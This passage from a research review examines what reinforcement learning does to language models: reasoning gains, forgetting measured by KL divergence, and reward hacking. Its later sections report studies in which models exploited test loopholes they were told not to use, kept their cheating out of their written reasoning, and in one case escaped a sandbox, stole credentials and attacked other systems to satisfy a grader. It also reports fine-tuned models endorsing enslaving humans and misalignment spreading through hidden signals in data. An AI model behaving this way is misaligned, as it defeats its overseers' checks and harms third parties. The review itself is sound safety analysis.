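Several groups have since tried to find out what the gains consist of. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined 20 released models, each of which started from a model that already wrote out long reasoning. Yang tested them with limits on how many tokens they could write, and divided each change in the one-attempt score into three parts:

- **Finishing:** answering before the tokens run out.
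- **Reliability:** being right once the answer is finished.
- **Reach:** solving problems that the original model got wrong eight times out of eight, minus the problems that only the original model solved.

With limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. The original models could often solve the problems but ran out of tokens. On problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the original models scored 44% at that limit and the trained models scored 68%. When Yang let the original models write 64,000 tokens, their score rose to 80%.

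Where the original model already had enough room, nearly all the gain was in reliability. Gains in reach never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and about five held up. The trained models solved hardly any new problems even though eight attempts is a lenient test, since a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem will fail all eight about two-thirds of the time.

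In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) traced most of the gain from training to a small share of tokens. They had a base model with 4 billion parameters answer 120 competition problems, and wherever its first choice of next token differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's choice instead. This changed only about 4% of tokens but raised the score from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised the score to 13.2%.

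The few borrowed tokens changed all the text that followed them, and answers became nearly twice as long. The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

Other results from 2026 give more support to the idea that reinforcement learning creates abilities. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems. They mostly saw the pattern Yue and colleagues reported, with better results with one attempt and worse results with 1,024 attempts. But on a planning task called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, the share of problems solved rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

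They also compared the strategies in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may not be new, since the base model might still use them in its next thousand answers. Training can widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves in practice by making rare strategies more or less common.

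The clearest evidence of new procedures comes from an artificial task in which researchers could check every step. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small network from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters. A rule might replace "ae" with "c", or "bc" with "a". They then gave the network longer strings and rewarded it only for ending with the right letter. For the harder strings, applying one rule at a time took more text than the network was allowed to write.

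The network first became better at applying single rules, then began to combine them, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a". It reused these shortcuts on other strings. Before training, the network had solved none of the 32 test problems on the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts. After training, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. A similar experiment, in which a pretrained language model simplified logical circuits, had comparable results.

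Yang's method would probably count much of this improvement as finishing, since the untrained network ran out of room. But the trained network finished by inventing valid steps it had never seen, so an improvement in finishing can also be a new procedure. Networks that had rarely seen several simplifying steps in a row were much worse at developing shortcuts, even when they had seen as many simplifying steps in total as more successful networks.

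Abdulsalam and colleagues also compared GRPO with rejection sampling. Both methods meet the explore-exploit criterion, so the label gives no reason to expect different results. Rejection sampling improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts.

The difference comes from what the methods do with failures. Suppose n of G attempts succeed, and a certain step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. GRPO changes the probability of that step roughly in proportion to

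k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

Suppose four of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in two of the successes and nine of the failures. The share of successes containing the step minus the share of failures containing it is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the step less likely. Rejection sampling discards the failures and trains on the successes, half of which contain the step.

When every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the reward under either method. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, dealt with this by finding problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 such problems and then resumed reinforcement learning. This small amount of supervised learning extended the range of problems from which the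 model could learn by reinforcement. Across five models, the procedure raised the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

Tasks with tools may leave more room for new abilities, because an agent can use one search result to decide what to search for next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on the same 200 questions, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating expert solutions. They gave the original model and both copies 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions that required two searches, the second depending on the first. The original model solved 77 questions, the copy trained by reinforcement learning solved 81 and the copy trained on expert solutions solved 73.

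The copy trained by reinforcement learning could solve five questions that the original model could not, and could no longer solve one that the original could. This is weak evidence of a difference, because a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. There is stronger evidence of a difference between the two copies. Only the copy trained by reinforcement learning could solve nine of the questions, and only the other copy could solve one. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

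As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that the usual training on checked answers mainly makes models more reliable. It can also teach a model new procedures when the base model has the necessary parts and sometimes succeeds. None of the models in these studies had more than 32 billion parameters, and companies train larger ones for much longer. The studies are therefore better evidence about which features of training matter than about the limits of reinforcement learning.

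### Forgetting and distance from the base model

New training can damage a model's old skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning did less of this damage than imitation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of copies with different settings. Among copies that performed equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had kept more of their old skills. The arguments about the label hardly address this damage, but someone who associates reinforcement learning with strange, unpredictable solutions might have expected the opposite result.

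The researchers then looked for something that would predict forgetting under either method. The best predictor was the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a question x from the new task, it is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) × log[ π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) ],

where the sum covers all possible answers y, π₀ is the model before fine-tuning and π is the model afterwards. To test many possible predictors cheaply, they used a small network that learned to recognise clothes and handwritten digits. They fine-tuned it to say whether a digit was even or odd, accepting any digit of the right kind as an answer, and measured how much it forgot about clothes. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The amount by which the network's weights had changed explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

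This task also shows why the two methods move a model by different amounts. Suppose the network sees an even digit and answers "4" with probability 0.6, "2" with 0.2 and "7" with 0.2. Both "4" and "2" are acceptable. If training only removes the wrong answer and scales up the others, the probabilities become 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "2". But if the training examples always give "2", the network moves towards answering "2" every time. KL(π ‖ π₀) is 0.22 for the first change and 1.61 for the second, about seven times as large.

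Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, policy-gradient training leads to the policy closest to the starting model among those that always succeed. The proof measures closeness by KL(π ‖ π₀), while their best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀ ‖ π). In the digit experiment, KL(π ‖ π₀) predicted forgetting nearly as well, explaining 93% of the variation.

Reinforcement learning differs from imitation in at least two ways that could matter here. The model trains on its own answers, and it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of these differences by comparing four methods on the science questions. GRPO and a simple form of REINFORCE used the model's own answers, but only GRPO learned from wrong ones. Supervised fine-tuning and SimPO used answers from elsewhere, and only SimPO learned from wrong ones. The two methods that used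 the model's own answers forgot less. Learning from wrong answers made little difference to forgetting, although it mattered for the string-rewriting network's shortcuts.

Two further tests give strong evidence against using the label "reinforcement learning" to predict forgetting. In the digit experiment, the researchers calculated which set of correct labels would change the network least. Supervised learning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They also trained a second model to imitate one trained by reinforcement learning, and the copy kept its old skills as well as the original.

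But reinforcement learning doesn't always protect old skills. Cheng and colleagues used it to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, and on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. They also fine-tuned both on solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The Gemma model got worse on every kind of task outside mathematics, while the smaller Qwen model improved on some. This fits the idea that examples do less damage when they resemble what the model would have written.

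### Cheating and what it spreads to

*Optimizer freedom*, porby's term, is hard to measure, but researchers can measure how often a model finds an unintended way to earn reward, which they call reward hacking. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning on language models, recommends calculating rewards with a program wherever possible, for instance by running tests on the model's code. The program gives a given answer the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run. When no program can score the answer, as with most questions of general helpfulness, developers have to use a reward model, whose mistakes the language model can learn to exploit.

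Reinforcement learning should therefore improve abilities most dependably where a program can check the work. Such a program can still have loopholes, though. The guide correctly points out that a test can't be flattered, but a model may be able to change how the test runs.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in the company's own coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. They deliberately left three loopholes in a set of programming tasks. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them, but the models learned to use them anyway in most runs.

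In another version, the researchers left the loopholes out of the prompt and instead first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers describing them. Two Olmo models learned to cheat, while two GPT-OSS models didn't. Across several tests of misbehaviour, the Olmo models gave bad responses between 5.7% and 12.8% of the time. Most of the increase came from a single test, "Frame Colleague", on which one model misbehaved 65% of the time.

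The most useful comparison is between models trained by reinforcement learning with loopholes and models given the same training without them. The label is the same for both groups, so it predicts no difference in behaviour. The larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more after training with loopholes. The result was less clear for the smaller model, because its misbehaviour also increased somewhat after training without loopholes.

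Cheating didn't reliably lead to wider misbehaviour, though. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the invented documents with the prompts, all four models learned to cheat, but the largest misbehaved less than before. The documents also made two of the models misbehave more before reinforcement learning began, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect.

Anthropic later ran a larger experiment, reported in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave a model of the company's large Opus class extensive reinforcement learning in 80 real training environments that they knew had loopholes. In simulated security tests, the resulting model, called Hacker-Opus, broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and keys, and attacked other organisations' computers to obtain an answer key. In one simulation, it had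 described its target as real before attacking. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never launched an unauthorised attack.

That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loopholes from the effect of more reinforcement learning. But the pattern of misbehaviour suggests the loopholes were responsible, because the model's written reasoning focused heavily on satisfying the grader. In tests with no clear grader and no harmful action that would earn a high score, the model appeared well behaved. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. This is close to what Christiano expected in his debate with Turner, at least for a model that developers have often rewarded for cheating.

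A developer who knew only that Hacker-Opus was trained with reinforcement learning might overestimate or underestimate its danger. A developer who also knew that cheating was often rewarded in that training could better predict what the model will do and when. This knowledge also matters for testing, because Qi and colleagues warn that ordinary behavioural tests hardly reveal the problem.

### Misbehaviour learned from examples

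Supervised fine-tuning on known examples can also produce harmful surprises, which is evidence against exploration being their main source. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an example first reported in 2025. Language models fine-tuned to write computer code with security flaws also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, and some claimed that humans should be enslaved.

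According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models. It didn't appear when the researchers fine-tuned models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The last comparison is especially informative because the training method and the kind of output stayed the same, and only the apparent reason for writing the code changed.

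These models had already been fine-tuned as assistants, perhaps with some reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a model that had never had any. But the new training included no reinforcement learning, and it caused the misbehaviour. The new training fails conditions B and C, so by Byrnes's argument its result should have been predictable. The examples determined what kind of code the models wrote, but not what the models would say about anything else.

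Training a model to imitate cheating can have a similar effect. *School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), describes models fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking in harmless tasks such as writing poetry. According to the forum post *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, the models then fantasised about setting up dictatorships and encouraged harmful actions. These models were given examples to copy, so they didn't have to discover how to cheat themselves.

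The same post argues that a model infers from its training what role it is playing. Its main evidence is that researchers can prevent the wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that the data is bad. The educational version of the insecure code fits this account too. The account may also help explain why reward hacking leads to broad misbehaviour in some models but not others, although nobody has yet shown that it does.

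Sometimes even the content of the training examples gives no sign that they can make a model misaligned. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes a teacher model that researchers had misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code. They asked it for sequences of numbers and removed any sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 911. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. A developer who inspected the data would have seen only harmless numbers, and would have found it more useful to know which model had written them.

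### Comparing the predictors

No single feature of training predicts every kind of behaviour:

| Behaviour | What the label suggests | What predicts it better |
|---|---|---|
| Solving new problems | Reinforcement learning finds solutions, while imitation only copies them | How often the model already succeeds, and whether a teacher supplies solutions |
| Keeping old skills | Reinforcement learning causes larger, stranger changes | How far the model's answers on the new task move from what they were |
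| Cheating | Models trained by reinforcement learning will cheat | Whether cheating earns reward, and whether the model finds out how |
| Misbehaving in unrelated situations | This is mainly a risk of reinforcement learning | What the training data rewards or demonstrates, and how the training presents it |

Distance from the original model has the best numerical support, but mostly as a predictor of forgetting, and it seems to predict other behaviour less well. Yue and colleagues added a penalty that kept a model closer to its starting point. The model scored about the same on one attempt as it did without the penalty, but it solved far fewer problems when given 128 attempts. Golechha and colleagues varied a similar penalty. In the version of their experiment with hints in the prompt, the smaller Olmo model misbehaved 4.0% of the time without the penalty and 4.3% of the time with the strongest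 one. With a strong penalty, the models were also more likely to leave their cheating out of their written reasoning. These comparisons involve few training runs, but they give no reason to treat a model as safe because it has stayed close to the original.

Who wrote the training data predicts forgetting well, new abilities fairly well, and misbehaviour poorly, because a model can learn to misbehave from its own successful cheating or from someone else's examples. The content of the data and the behaviour of the model that produced it are better predictors of misbehaviour.

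Sparse rewards are harder to assess because the experiments seldom vary sparsity alone. Sparsity clearly affects whether a model can learn. The robot example from porby suggests that it also leads to unintended solutions, but this is less clear. The string-rewriting network got a single reward at the end, and the checker would have accepted invalid steps as long as the last letter was right. With GRPO, the network still learned mostly valid shortcuts. The models in the loophole experiments were rewarded mainly for passing tests, and they learned to cheat. The results may differ because cheating reliably earned reward in the coding tasks, while invalid steps in the rewriting task often led to failure.

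The predictors also differ in when a developer can use them. Before training starts, the developer can find out who wrote the examples, look for loopholes in the reward and measure how often the model already succeeds. The developer can measure the distance from the original model only once training is under way, but can do so on the new task without testing every old skill.
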